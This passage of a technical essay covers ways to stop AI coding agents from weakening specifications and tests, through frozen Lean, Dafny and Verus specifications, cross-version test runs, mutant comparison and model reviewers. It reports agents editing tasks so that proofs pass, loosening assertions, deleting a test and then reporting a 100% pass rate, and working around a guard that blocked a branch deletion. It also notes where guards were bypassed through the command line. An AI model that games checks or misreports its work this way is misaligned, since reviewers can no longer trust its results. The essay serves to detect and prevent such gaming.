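Refinement is stricter because it counts every excluded input, whether or not any caller uses it. The more lenient test suits BMC-Agent because an agent has only just guessed the contract, and the first guess is often too broad. The lenient test is riskier for a contract that people have approved and published. Code outside the project can call `read_u32`, so an unknown caller could still pass it too little data.

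### Missing contracts, missing proofs and small programs

Most projects have tests but no contracts to compare. Even public Dafny code is scarce. Yan and colleagues had about 1,200 usable programs after cleaning the code they found online, and had to generate the rest of their data from Python. They also cite a project in which two computer scientists needed about 220 hours to write formal specifications for 50 beginner-level programs. Language models can now do much of this writing, but someone still has to confirm that a generated contract specifies what the project needs.

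Solvers also fail to find proofs that exist. DafnyCert could not automatically certify 72 of the 587 strong contracts. Dafny usually stopped without a proof within a few seconds, so more time would probably not have helped. The completed proofs needed a median of 32 extra lines, mostly to prove facts about sequences or other repeated structures step by step. For weak contracts, the usual difficulty was finding a suitable input. The search for a second program reached its 300-second limit on 97 methods.

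Agents can supply many of the missing proofs. Claude Sonnet 5 completed its 336 certificates for about $0.27 each. Nobody has to trust the model, because Dafny checks the result and a separate program checks that the model changed neither the method nor its contract. A project could likewise ask a coding agent to prove that its edited contract refines the old one, and send the edit to a person if the agent can't.

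The evidence comes mostly from small programs. Silva and colleagues used self-contained benchmark methods and left out 2,612 others that Dafny could not verify. When the largest model in *Re:Form* wrote contracts for programs assembled from several functions, only 14.0% passed verification, although newer models would probably do better. BMC-Agent handles larger code by checking each function separately, which took about 85 seconds per function in the operating-system run. But its guarantees hold only up to a chosen execution length, so a function that passes with eight repetitions of a loop may still fail on the ninth.

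## Frozen specifications in machine-checked code

A project can avoid comparing contracts by forbidding the agent to change them. The agent may read a frozen specification but must return it unchanged, along with a program and a proof that the program satisfies it. A tool then only has to check that the specification has not changed. This check is quick and always gives an answer, whereas a solver may fail to determine whether one contract implies another.

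Freezing the specification is difficult in practice because the agent has to edit the files that contain it. In Dafny, a method's contract sits directly above its code, and the hints the verifier needs, such as loop invariants, sit between the lines of code. An enforcement tool therefore has to separate the text the agent may change from the text it may not.

### Enforcing the freeze

One solution is to ignore any edits the agent makes outside its permitted regions. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 43 Lean software projects with a total of 2,705 specifications. Markers in the files show where the agent may write. When the agent has finished, the grader copies only the text between the markers into a fresh copy of the original project. If an agent had loosened the postcondition of `apply_discount`, grading would still use the original. The grader doesn't have to detect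 such edits, and Ye and colleagues don't report how many it undid.

Four agent configurations produced 21,640 results in the benchmark's two modes. The grader rejected 368 of them (about 1.7%) because their proofs relied on an unapproved axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The usual cause was a standard Lean command that settles a question by running compiled code, which bypasses the small core of Lean that checks proofs. These rejections are a poor measure of cheating because an agent can trigger them while proving a true statement. In a library that encodes data with 58 characters, for example, GPT-5.5 used the command to prove that encoding and then decoding a digit gives back the same digit. This is true, but the command caused 28 of the project's 53 specifications to fail in that run.

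*DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) addresses the risk that a model can change a Dafny program when it rewrites the whole program to add annotations. In the paper's example, the original code sets `b` to `a+1`, and the model's version sets it to `a`. DafnyPro uses Dafny's parser to find the added annotations, strips them out, and discards the attempt unless the remainder is identical to the original program. Removing annotations with ad hoc rules can damage the code. The makers of an existing benchmark used such rules, and 70 of its 782 programs no longer compiled as a result. Banerjee and colleagues repaired all 70 with their tool.

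In *TLA-Verus*, Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) translate descriptions of distributed systems into Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, and have models prove properties of these systems. The model may add definitions and proofs, but it may not change any contract, definition or executable code given in the task. A further check rejects any new statement that Verus would accept without proof.

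They ran eleven models on three sets of tasks and classified each model's final attempts at the tasks it never solved. On VerusBench, a set of 150 short programs, 5% of these attempts contained a proof that verified only because the model had edited the task. On the two sets of translated systems, the figures were 1% and 0%. The task format may explain much of this difference. Models returned the entire file on VerusBench but only the body of the proof on the other two sets, which left them little opportunity to edit anything else. The share on VerusBench also varied by model. It was 27% for GPT-5.6-terra and 24% for Grok-4.5, but from only 66 and 21 attempts.

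A project can also block the edit when the agent tries to make it. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026), agents write verified programs that check solvers' answers. Once reviewers have approved a specification, a guard blocks the implementing agents from writing to its file. Philipp tested the guard with three deliberate edits, and two got through because it covered the editing tools but not the command line. After repairs, the guard stopped all three, but Philipp wrote the repairs for these specific edits and warns that the next variant might still get through.

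Philipp's guard also runs under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable it might succeed. Even an agent with a legitimate task can work around a guard. When a guard stopped one such agent from deleting an old branch of the project, the agent tried a different command, which a separate safeguard blocked. Strelbytska and colleagues run the agent and the program that accepts its work under different accounts, and the agent has no direct access to the official copy of the project. Vero's fresh copy gives similar protection because the agent's changes to its own copy of the specification don't affect the grading.

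### When the same text means something else

An agent can change what a specification means without editing its text. Suppose the contract of `apply_discount` requires the result to be a "fair price", which another file defines. Editing that definition changes what the function must do. In Lean, even a symbol such as ≤ gets its meaning from definitions in the surrounding code. The freeze therefore has to cover every definition that the specification uses, directly or indirectly, and the agent must not be able to override those definitions from its own part of the project.

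Assumptions are a separate problem. Because a false assumption implies anything, an agent that can add assumptions can satisfy any contract without editing it.

A proof can also be about something other than the program that runs. During Vero's development, Ye and colleagues found a submission to a shortest-path library whose proofs were valid but described different code from the code that would have run. The program's output matched the reference on all 20,440 graphs they generated, so comparing outputs would not have exposed the substitution. A stronger specification would not have helped either, so they changed the grader to reject all submissions of this kind.

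For these reasons, Vero's grader also screens the definitions that an agent adds. Fixed rules flag suspicious definitions, and a language model judges most of those flagged. Screening can still miss problems. Philipp's system compares the unproved assumptions in the code with an approved list, but the tool that did this missed two of four hidden assumptions because it searched the text of certain files line by line instead of the program that the verifier read. After Philipp repaired this tool too, it caught all four.

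### Mistakes in the frozen text

Freezing a specification also preserves its mistakes. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) had models write verified programs for thousands of formal specifications, which the models were blocked from altering. They inspected five randomly chosen successes for each language and source, at most 125 programs in all. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. A model could satisfy a weak specification with a trivial solution, which the verifier would correctly accept.

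These percentages cover only programs that passed verification. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so they may make up a smaller share of the whole benchmark. But developers who rely on verification also see only the programs that passed, as Bursuc and colleagues did.

A specification can also leave out something its writers took for granted. One Vero project assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The reference program uses an efficient method that is hard to reason about. Three of the four agent configurations instead wrote a program that tries every possible assignment, and proved that it met all 19 specifications. With 20 workers and 20 jobs, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments. No specification limited the running time, so the agents had done nothing wrong.

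Other mistakes make a specification impossible to meet. Ye and colleagues found 38 faulty specifications in 9 of the 43 projects, even though people had already reviewed them. In one project, a function classifies the characters of an encoded text. One specification required it to accept "=" as padding, while another required it to reject a range of characters that included "=", so no program could satisfy both. The correction excluded "=" from the range, a legitimate weakening that an agent working under a freeze could not have made.

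A freeze blocks useful strengthenings as well. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, train models with a score that depends on an exact match between the given specification and the submitted one:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| fully verified, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| partial proof, specification unchanged | 0 to 1 |
| verified, specification changed | −1 to 0 |
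| nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| something assumed that the model had to prove | −2 or less |

A model that extended the contract of `apply_discount` to require an error for negative percentages would score below one that left its proof unfinished. This scoring makes sense in training, where the specification defines the exercise and a simple rule is hard to exploit. In a working project, however, the same edit might be an improvement.

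### Changing a frozen specification

If the shop decides to cap its discounts at 15 francs, the frozen contract of `apply_discount` goes out of date. The project then needs a way to update the contract without letting the agent decide what the new version should require.

In Philipp's system, an agent that finds a specification unworkable may report a conflict, with evidence, but may not resolve it. In Vero, an agent can submit stronger evidence, a Lean-checked proof that no program can satisfy a specification or that several specifications contradict each other. People examined each proof against the original software before changing anything. This review was necessary because even a correct proof of conflict doesn't determine the right correction. For example, four specifications in one project failed for very large inputs, and the first proposed correction was wrong. A second auditing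 agent caught the error. After the final correction, Ye and colleagues proved that the reference program met the new versions.

Conflict reports mostly reveal specifications that demand too much, because an agent has a reason to look for a fault in the specification when it cannot finish its task. A weak specification does not stop the agent from finishing, so reviewers have to look for weak specifications themselves.

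An agent may also report a conflict because the proof is hard. Strelbytska and colleagues have a second agent check such claims. In one run, the proving agent claimed that a protocol could elect two leaders at once and described ten steps that would lead to this. The reviewing agent found that the specification did not permit the first step, and correctly rejected the claim. The proving agent then proved that two leaders could never be elected at once, but only because a different mistake in the specification prevented any machine in a cluster of two or more from standing for election.

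Review before the freeze can catch some of these faults. In Philipp's system, a person checks that each specification expresses the intended requirements, and other agents search for counterexamples. One specification, which defines the meaning of a language used inside Verus, went through six reviews before Philipp froze it. Four of the reviews found faults, although the system's own tool had reported full success every time. The reviewing agents mostly used the same model as the agents whose work they reviewed, so they may miss some of the same faults.

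*Spec-Driven Hardware Evolution via Executable Contract Refinement and Proof-Guided RTL Update* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for planned changes in which each new version of a chip design starts with the approval of a new contract. The contract consists of a reference program and rules for comparing the chip with it, including which inputs are allowed and when to read the outputs. The system drafts the new contract from the old one and a feature request. It tests the draft on both the new behaviour and the behaviour that should stay the same, and it checks that the rules don't exclude inputs they ought to allow. A designer then approves the contract or asks for changes.

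After approval, the system updates the chip design and checks it against the contract without human involvement. It returns to the designer only if the contract needs revision. For `apply_discount`, whoever sets the shop's prices would take the designer's role and would have to approve one changed formula instead of reading every edit the agent makes. Zhao and colleagues tried the workflow on one component of an AI chip, so it is unclear how often larger projects would have to go back for approval.

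Freezing a specification takes almost no effort, but producing one worth freezing takes time. People spent between several hours and a few days on each Vero project, much of it reviewing translated definitions and specifications.

### Read-only test files

A project without formal specifications can freeze its tests instead, either by making the test files read-only or by running the agent's program against a clean copy of them. Microsoft's FrogNano team used a clean copy, which defeated every confirmed attempt to weaken the tests.

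Frozen tests protect much less than a frozen contract, because an agent can still special-case the tested inputs, as agents did in *ImpossibleBench*. A verifier with the full contract would reject a version of `apply_discount` that returned the right price only for the tested input.

It is also harder to work out what else to freeze. Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, but no tool lists everything that can affect a test, such as the seed data that Wahl's agent changed.

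Most agents also have to write new tests, which a freeze on the old ones does not cover. Philipp planted seven tests that checked nothing, for example because their assertions were always true, and the system accepted all seven. It rejected them after Philipp added a check for these seven patterns. However, a test can contain a real assertion and still never reach the code it is supposed to check, and Philipp leaves such tests to reviewers.

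Finally, tests in an ordinary repository must change more often than a reviewed contract. One contract can cover every discount, while a suite may contain dozens of expected prices, and the cap would make many of them wrong at once. If every such edit needs approval, reviewers may start approving them without reading.

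## Checking ordinary test suites: diffs, cross-version runs and mutants

Most projects have no contracts for a solver to compare, and they cannot freeze tests that must change along with the program. They can still gather evidence about a test edit in ways that range from reading the text of the tests, which takes seconds, to running the suite on thousands of altered programs.

| Check | What it needs | What it can prove |
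|---|---|---|
| Compare the text of the tests | both versions of the test files | the new suite refines the old one, if the edit only adds tests |
| Run both test versions on both program versions | two working builds | the new suite does not refine the old one |
| Compare the mutants that each suite detects | many test runs | the new suite does not refine the old one |
| Generate inputs on which the program versions differ | two working builds and a language model | the program's behaviour changed |
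| Have a language model review the edit | a model call | nothing, unless the model supplies a counterexample |

### Comparing the text

A diff tool for tests matches each test with its earlier version and lists removed assertions, new skip markers and changed inputs. Milanese and colleagues used RefactoringMiner, which recognises renamed and moved methods, to avoid counting a renamed test as a deletion. They counted an assertion as removed if its code no longer occurred in the test, so changing "equals 180" to "equals 185" counts as one removal and one addition, and so does changing it to the weaker "is not None".

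An edit can also affect a test without touching it, as with the `check_price` helper. Of the pull requests that changed test code, 16% changed only code outside the test and setup methods, such as helpers, fields and imports. Milanese and colleagues traced changes in helper functions to the tests that call them, but only for helpers in the same class as the test.

A tool that reads only text can misread an assertion. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python test that contained `assertTrue(len(acls), 1)`. This looks like a comparison with 1, but the second argument is only the message that Python prints if the test fails, so the assertion accepts any non-empty list. An agent replaced it with a comparison against the exact list, which made the test much stricter. A tool that took the original for an exact comparison would have missed that change in strictness.

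A diff can prove refinement in one common case, when an edit only adds tests. The tool still has to check that the added files don't affect the existing tests. In pytest, for example, a new `conftest.py` can replace a fixture that existing tests use. Most other edits require someone to run the tests.

### Running both versions of the test on both versions of the program

Two versions of a test and two versions of a program allow four runs. Developers normally see only the result of the new test on the new program. The most useful of the other runs are the old test on the new program and the new test on the old program.

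If the old test fails on the new program, the suite could not have passed without the test edit. The new suite then accepts a program that the old suite rejects, so the new program is a counterexample to refinement. If the old program passes the old suite but fails the new test, it is a counterexample in the other direction, so the edit added a requirement. When both happen, the suites are incomparable.

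The following table applies this to the exact-value test for `apply_discount`, which originally required 180:

| Change | Old test, old program | Old test, new program | New test, old program | New test, new program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap added, test now "equals 185" | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Cap added, test now "is not None" | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Bug introduced, test now "equals 20" | pass | fail | fail | pass |
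| Bug left in place, test now "is not None" | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Assertion moved into a helper | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The runs distinguish "equals 185" from "is not None", because the looser test passes with or without the cap, so it doesn't check the new policy. They can't distinguish the cap from the newly introduced bug, because that depends on what the shop asked for. Four passes also don't prove an edit harmless, because the repaired `apply_discount` passes both "equals 180" and "is not None".

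Legitimate program changes often make old tests fail. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs*, started with 5,909 changed tests from 15 open-source Java projects. They kept a test only if its old version passed on the old program and failed on the new one, and its new version passed on the new program. This left 2,678 tests, or 45%. Some of the other edits were not needed for the test to pass, and some of the other tests may not have run. All 5,909 edits were already in the projects' histories, so a rule blocking every test edit needed for a pass would have stopped nearly half of them.

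It can also be hard to find out why the old test fails. In one commit to Apache Druid, a database, the developers changed 18 methods. The broken test called two of them directly, but it failed because a class it reached only indirectly had begun to store the original event instead of a copy. A reviewer who checked only the methods named in the test would have found no reason to edit it.

A new test that accompanies a bug fix should usually fail on the old program. Leith (2026), in *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests*, checked this by restoring the program files to their state before each fix and running the test that came with it. In a tool written entirely by Claude Sonnet 4.6, 96.6% of 298 tests failed, compared with 97.7% in Django and 95.4% in Pandas, where humans wrote most of the tests. When a test still passed, it was usually because its assertion was loose or its input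 gave the same result under the old and new rules. Fewer than 5% of the tests passed, so a reviewer could look at each one without much extra work.

Stale tests pass on both program versions but no longer check the changed behaviour, so pass/fail results don't reveal them. *MuMuTestUp* (2026) runs the old tests on both versions and records whether they cover less of the code or detect fewer mutants on the new one. A drop suggests that a test needs updating.

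### A gate with one correct and one buggy program

Liu and colleagues used a similar check to repair the tests in programming tasks used to train coding agents. Each task has buggy code, a correct fix, and tests that the buggy code fails and the correct fix passes. In 5,351 of 17,861 tasks, a language model could write a plausible but wrong fix that passed every test. For example, one test called a function that inverts an image but didn't check the result, so a version that returned the image unchanged passed.

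An agent then rewrote the tests, and a separate program accepted each new suite only if the correct code passed it and the buggy code failed it. The program accepted 4,909 suites. In another 281 cases, the agent decided that the original tests were strong enough. The other 161 attempts failed, mostly because the original tests did not give the expected results when the program reran them.

The gate is a weak check because the original suites already met its condition. An unchanged suite would have passed, and a suite that dropped an old requirement would also have passed if at least one of its tests still failed on the buggy code. The gate runs each suite on only two programs, but refinement must hold for every program.

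Liu and colleagues later added a check with a third program, a wrong fix that passes the original suite and must fail the new one. They have run it on 20 tasks. In one, doccmd, a tool that runs commands on the code examples in documentation, was supposed to gain support for whole directories while respecting the user's choice of file extensions. The wrong fix always looked for `.md` and `.rst` files. It passed the original tests and failed three of the new ones, which proves that the edit added a requirement but not that it kept all the old ones.

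Training results suggest that the new tests were better on average. A small model trained with them solved 59.1% of the tasks in a separate benchmark after 200 steps. The same model, trained on the same tasks with the original tests, never exceeded 55.5% in the first 350 steps.

### Missing builds

Cross-version runs require both versions of the program to build. Milanese and colleagues tried to build 391 Java repositories automatically, with different build tools and Java versions, and succeeded with 150. They obtained complete runs before and after a pull request in only 95. A project's own developers normally have a working build, so this requirement limits researchers and outside tools more than the project itself.

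A new test may also fail to compile against the old program because it calls a function that did not exist yet. This failure shows nothing about what the test requires, so a tool should record it as "no result" rather than as a failed assertion.

The tool must also use the right old version. GitHub records the main branch as it was when someone opened the pull request, but other people may have merged changes since then. Milanese and colleagues instead used the last version before the merge, so that the two runs differed only by the pull request.

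### Comparing kill sets

Two programs are a small sample. Mutants, slightly altered copies of the program, provide many more. A suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test fails. Developers usually summarise the result as the percentage of mutants killed, but this score may not show that the suite has stopped checking a requirement.

Suppose a tool creates 100 mutants. The old suite kills 80 and the new one kills 82, but only 74 of those are mutants that the old suite also killed. The score rises by two points, yet the new suite accepts six programs that the old one rejected. If the tests are deterministic, any one of these six proves that the new suite doesn't refine the old one.

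A lost mutant doesn't prove that the edit was wrong. If a programmer rightly loosens the search test to accept any position of a repeated value, the test will also accept a mutant that returns the last position. The tool can show this mutant to a reviewer, who will find it easier to decide whether the project should forbid that behaviour than to judge a percentage.

Even if the new suite kills every mutant the old one killed, that does not prove refinement, because mutants represent only a few of the ways a program can be wrong. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, collected programs with mistakes made by language models, discarded the easy ones and kept the hardest for each task. They then drew small test suites that killed as many mutants as the full pool of tests. On average, these suites contained an input that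 triggered the fault for only 32% of the programs, and their assertions detected 1–2% of the faults. The rates are low partly because the researchers chose difficult faults, but they also found that mutants did not resemble these faults the way mutants resemble human mistakes.

Leith mutated the lines that each commit had changed, and individual tests killed only 45–53% of the mutants. Tests from the same commits had caught more than 95% of the real bugs when he reverted the fixes. He concludes that mutation scores can help rank test suites of the same size but don't show how many real bugs a suite will catch.

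*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) compared kill sets directly. One model wrote a test suite for each of five Python programs, then a second model call received the surviving mutants and wrote tests to kill them. The resulting suites killed 105 mutants that suites written in a single attempt missed, and missed none that those suites killed. However, the two methods started from separately generated suites, which vary widely. In five attempts on one program, the same model's first suites killed 69, 168, 50, 62 and 65 mutants. In a second experiment, Otterson kept the first suite fixed and only added tests, which killed an average of 78% of the survivors. Adding tests can't lose a mutant, so only the gain was informative in that experiment.

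Otterson's work also shows how a fault in the measuring tool can look like a real difference. An early analysis found a huge difference between models from two companies, but an output limit had been cutting off one model's longer replies. A tool that compares kill sets can likewise report a false difference between test suites if one doesn't load properly, so it should first confirm that both suites pass on the unaltered program and run the intended tests.

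This requirement is a problem when the program's behaviour has changed. After the shop caps its discounts, the old exact-value test fails on the new program before the tool makes any mutants. If the new tests pass on the old program, the tool can compare both suites on that program. Otherwise, it has to leave out the conflicting tests and compare the rest. For `apply_discount`, it could still confirm that both suites reject a mutant that lacks the error check for percentages above 100.

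### Mutants that break one requirement

If ten tests kill the same mutant, someone could delete nine of them and the suite would still kill it. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) made more precise mutants for 165 open-source applications. For each mutant, they chose a test and had a coding agent alter the program to fail that test by violating a single requirement. They then had agents remove side effects that made other tests fail. Of the final mutants, 73% failed exactly one test in the reference suite, so deleting that test would leave the mutant undetected.

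The median application has 67 mutants and 679 test functions, so many tests still have no mutant of their own. Developers could make mutants for the requirements they most want to protect, such as the requirement that a 120% discount produces an error.

The benchmark also suggests what a project could lose by replacing its whole suite. The reference suites kill every mutant. Claude Opus 5 wrote new suites from detailed specifications, and although 96% of its tests were valid, they killed only 55.5% of the mutants. GPT-6 Astra's suites killed 50.1%. Some of the missing tests needed particular combinations of inputs. In one application, a command had to accept several file paths, and a mutant that ignored the second path passed a test with one path but failed a test with two.

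### What mutants cost

Running a 60-second test suite on each of 2,000 mutants takes 120,000 seconds, or about 33 hours on one machine. Real projects can have many more mutants. *PITMuS* (2026) lists 17,992 for commons-lang3, a Java library of about 85,000 lines. At 60 seconds each, these would take twelve and a half days.

A tool can save most of this time by mutating only the code that the edited tests run, and by running only those tests. Forty mutants at 5 seconds each take 200 seconds, or 400 seconds for both versions of the tests. Other tests in the suite may still kill some of the mutants that the edited tests no longer kill, so the tool has to run the full suite on each of those mutants. If there are six, this adds six minutes.

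The tool should mutate the code that the edited tests run, even if that code hasn't changed. If an agent loosens a test without changing the program, a tool that mutates only changed program lines will have nothing to mutate.

Google has used mutants in code review for years, but for a different purpose. According to *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), its system mutated only the code a developer had changed and showed surviving mutants to the developer and the reviewers. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) says the system reported at most seven mutants per changed file, because developers might stop using it if it showed too many. *Sentinel* (2021) adds that the system made at most one mutant per covered line, skipped lines that developers had found uninteresting, and did not calculate a score.

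These reports help developers find missing tests for new code. They don't compare the old suite with the new one, so they can't show which mutants the old suite caught and the new one misses. A change that edited only tests would probably produce no mutants.

Meta's ACH system makes a small number of mutants related to a particular concern. Otterson describes it as three agents that create faults, filter out mutants that behave like the original, and write tests to catch the rest. A team worried about overcharging customers could use this approach to make a few relevant mutants instead of thousands of arbitrary ones.

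ACH needs the filter because some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original program. Suppose a programmer writes the cap on discounts as "if the discount is above 15, set it to 15". Changing "above 15" to "15 or above" has no effect, since a discount of exactly 15 stays at 15, so no correct test can kill the mutant. Equivalent mutants make a suite's score hard to interpret because nobody knows the highest possible score. They cause less trouble when comparing two suites' kill sets, since neither suite kills them.

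Flaky tests are a bigger problem for the comparison. If a test randomly fails when the old suite runs on a mutant but passes when the new suite does, the tool reports the mutant as lost, even though neither suite reliably detects it. The tool should repeat the runs for every apparent loss and use the same random inputs for both suites.

### Repair loops that loosen assertions

Many test generators repair their own output. They run a new test, send any failure message to a language model, and repeat until the test passes or the attempts run out. The system in *Improving LLM-Driven Test Generation by Learning from Mocking Information* (2026) treats a failing test as wrong and the program as right. This is reasonable for a program known to work, but if the program has a bug, such a loop may rewrite the test that exposed it.

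In *Escaping the Self-Repair Trap*, Li, Yu and Yuan (2026) measured how repair affects assertions. In their example, a test adds a connection to a pool, and the model must write an assertion that checks the result. The first attempt requires exactly one connection under the name "default" and fails because the pool uses another name. The second requires more than zero connections under "default" and fails for the same reason. The third requires only that the connection manager is not null, and it passes. The correct repair keeps the exact count and uses the right name.

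Li and colleagues tested ChatAssert, a system with such a loop, on 500 tests from Java projects. Each test had one missing assertion. They measured how many mutants each generated assertion killed compared with the original human-written one, using only the tests for which every method had produced a passing assertion:

| Method | Qwen3-Coder-30B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| `assertTrue(true)` | 39.8% | 41.9% |
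| One attempt without repair | 92.8% | 91.7% |
| ChatAssert, with repair | 87.5% | 86.3% |

The meaningless assertion in the first row scores about 40% because some mutants make the test fail before it reaches the assertion. Without repair, a real assertion adds about 50 percentage points to this baseline. With ChatAssert's repair loop, it adds about a tenth less than that. ChatAssert also uses different prompts, so the loop may not account for the whole difference. But assertions that first passed in later rounds of repair killed fewer mutants than those that passed early, as we would expect if the model loosens assertions to make them pass.

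The loop did raise the share of passing tests, from 61% to 73% with GPT-5-mini. Li and colleagues did better by giving the model more information before it wrote the assertion. Their system lets the model query values from the running program, such as the number of connections in the pool, and doesn't repair failures afterwards. With GPT-5-mini, 88% of its assertions passed, and on the tests that all methods passed, they killed 92.8% of the mutants. But the system treats the program's current behaviour as correct, so it would also write an assertion that matches a bug.

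*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) describes more drastic repairs by a system that tests the user interface of a business application. In its fourth attempt to repair one test, the system replaced a check that a value equals 5 with one that accepts almost any value except zero. In another case, it deleted a test it could not repair and then reported that 100% of the remaining tests passed. Lee recommends that a person approve every changed assertion and every deleted test.

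*LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey, also separates repairs to a test's setup from changes to its oracle, because they need different evidence. If a test fails because of a missing import, the error message can justify the repair, but a failed assertion doesn't show whether the test or the program is wrong. A project could therefore let an agent repair imports and setup freely but require approval for changes to assertions. A complete ban on changing assertions would go too far, since the right repair in the connection-pool example was a change inside the assertion.

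### Inputs that reveal a change in behaviour

All the checks so far use inputs from existing tests. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) generates new inputs to find out how a change affects a Python program. It runs each generated test on the old and new versions and looks for a different output, a different type of error, or an error in only one version.

The changed code may be hard to reach. In one example, a developer changed an internal function, `_run_validator`. The tool traced the calls backwards from it to the public function `validate`. It then gave a language model the change and instructions for calling `validate`, and had it write tests. After each round, the tool measured which changed lines the tests had run and prompted the model for more tests if any lines had been missed. It stopped when the tests covered all the changed lines or coverage no longer improved.

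The tool found a difference in behaviour in 78.2% of 463 pull requests. In the others, the change may not have affected behaviour, or the tool may have missed an input that would have revealed a difference.

These differences give a reviewer information that doesn't depend on the edited tests. If an agent changes an expected value from 180 to 185, the old program should return 180 for that input and the new one 185. If both versions return 180, the change to the program can't explain the edit to the test. Hu and colleagues also combined their tool with Testora, which checks whether differences in behaviour contradict the pull request's description. Together, they found bugs that earlier methods had missed.

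A difference can also be due to chance, so Hu and colleagues repeat each test once on both versions and discard it if either result changes. This removes most tests that often fail at random, but one that fails half the time still has a one in eight chance of appearing as a difference. Their tool also handles only pull requests that change one to three program files, so it can't check an edit that changes only the tests.

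### Language models as reviewers of test edits

A language model can read the request, the program and the test edit together, so it can judge questions the other checks leave open. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to look for weakened assertions in 92,054 test repairs made by language models. To measure its accuracy, one of the researchers judged a random sample of 382 repairs without seeing the model's answers, and agreed with the model on 375 of them (98%).

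This figure is a poor guide to how many weakened tests the model would miss. The model and the person agreed on 375 repairs, and only seven of those were weakenings. A reviewer who approved everything would therefore have agreed with the person at least 96% of the time. The model caught only half of the weakenings in the sample if all seven disagreements were weakenings it missed, and all of them if none were. It also had the developers' own version of each repair for comparison, an advantage that a reviewer of new edits would not have.

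A model can give inconsistent judgments about whether a test suite is weak. Liu and colleagues used the same model, Qwen3.8-27B, to find weak test suites and later to strengthen them. It first labeled 5,351 suites weak, but in the strengthening step it labeled 281 of those not weak.

However, Liu and colleagues required the model to write alternative fixes and run the tests on them, rather than decide from reading alone. When a model reviews test edits, a project could likewise ask it to write a program that passes the new suite but fails the old one, then run both suites on that program. A person still has to decide whether the project should reject the program.

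### One edit through all the checks

Suppose the shop asks for its cap of 15 francs, and an agent changes the last line of the repaired `apply_discount` to:

```python
return price - min(price * percent / 100, 15)
```

This is correct. The agent also changes the exact-value test from "equals 180" to "is at least 180". All three tests pass.

The diff shows that an exact comparison has become a looser one. This is a reason to look more closely, but the old value of 180 did have to change.

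In the cross-version runs, the old test fails on the new program, which returns 185, so some edit to the test was necessary. But the new test passes on the old program, which returns 180, so it doesn't check that the cap exists.

Both versions of the test pass on the old program, so a tool can compare their kill sets on it. The old return line, `price - price * percent / 100`, has three arithmetic operators, and replacing each in turn with each of the other three gives nine mutants. The old exact-value test kills all nine. The new test and the range test together kill eight but may miss `price - price / percent / 100`, which charges 199.80 francs for the coat.

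Whether they miss it depends on the range test's random inputs. If these include a percentage of 0, the mutant divides by zero and fails. The new suite then kills all nine mutants, as the old one did. But the new suite would still accept a program that gives customers only half their discount and charges 190 francs.

Running both versions of the program on generated inputs shows what the agent changed. With a percentage of 10, the result for a price of 200 rises from 180 to 185, while the result for a price of 100 stays at 90. Both versions raise an error for a percentage of 120. These results match the request, so the program can stay as it is.

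A human or model reviewer can now ask the agent to change the test to "equals 185". The corrected test fails on both the old program and a mutant that caps discounts at 16 francs.
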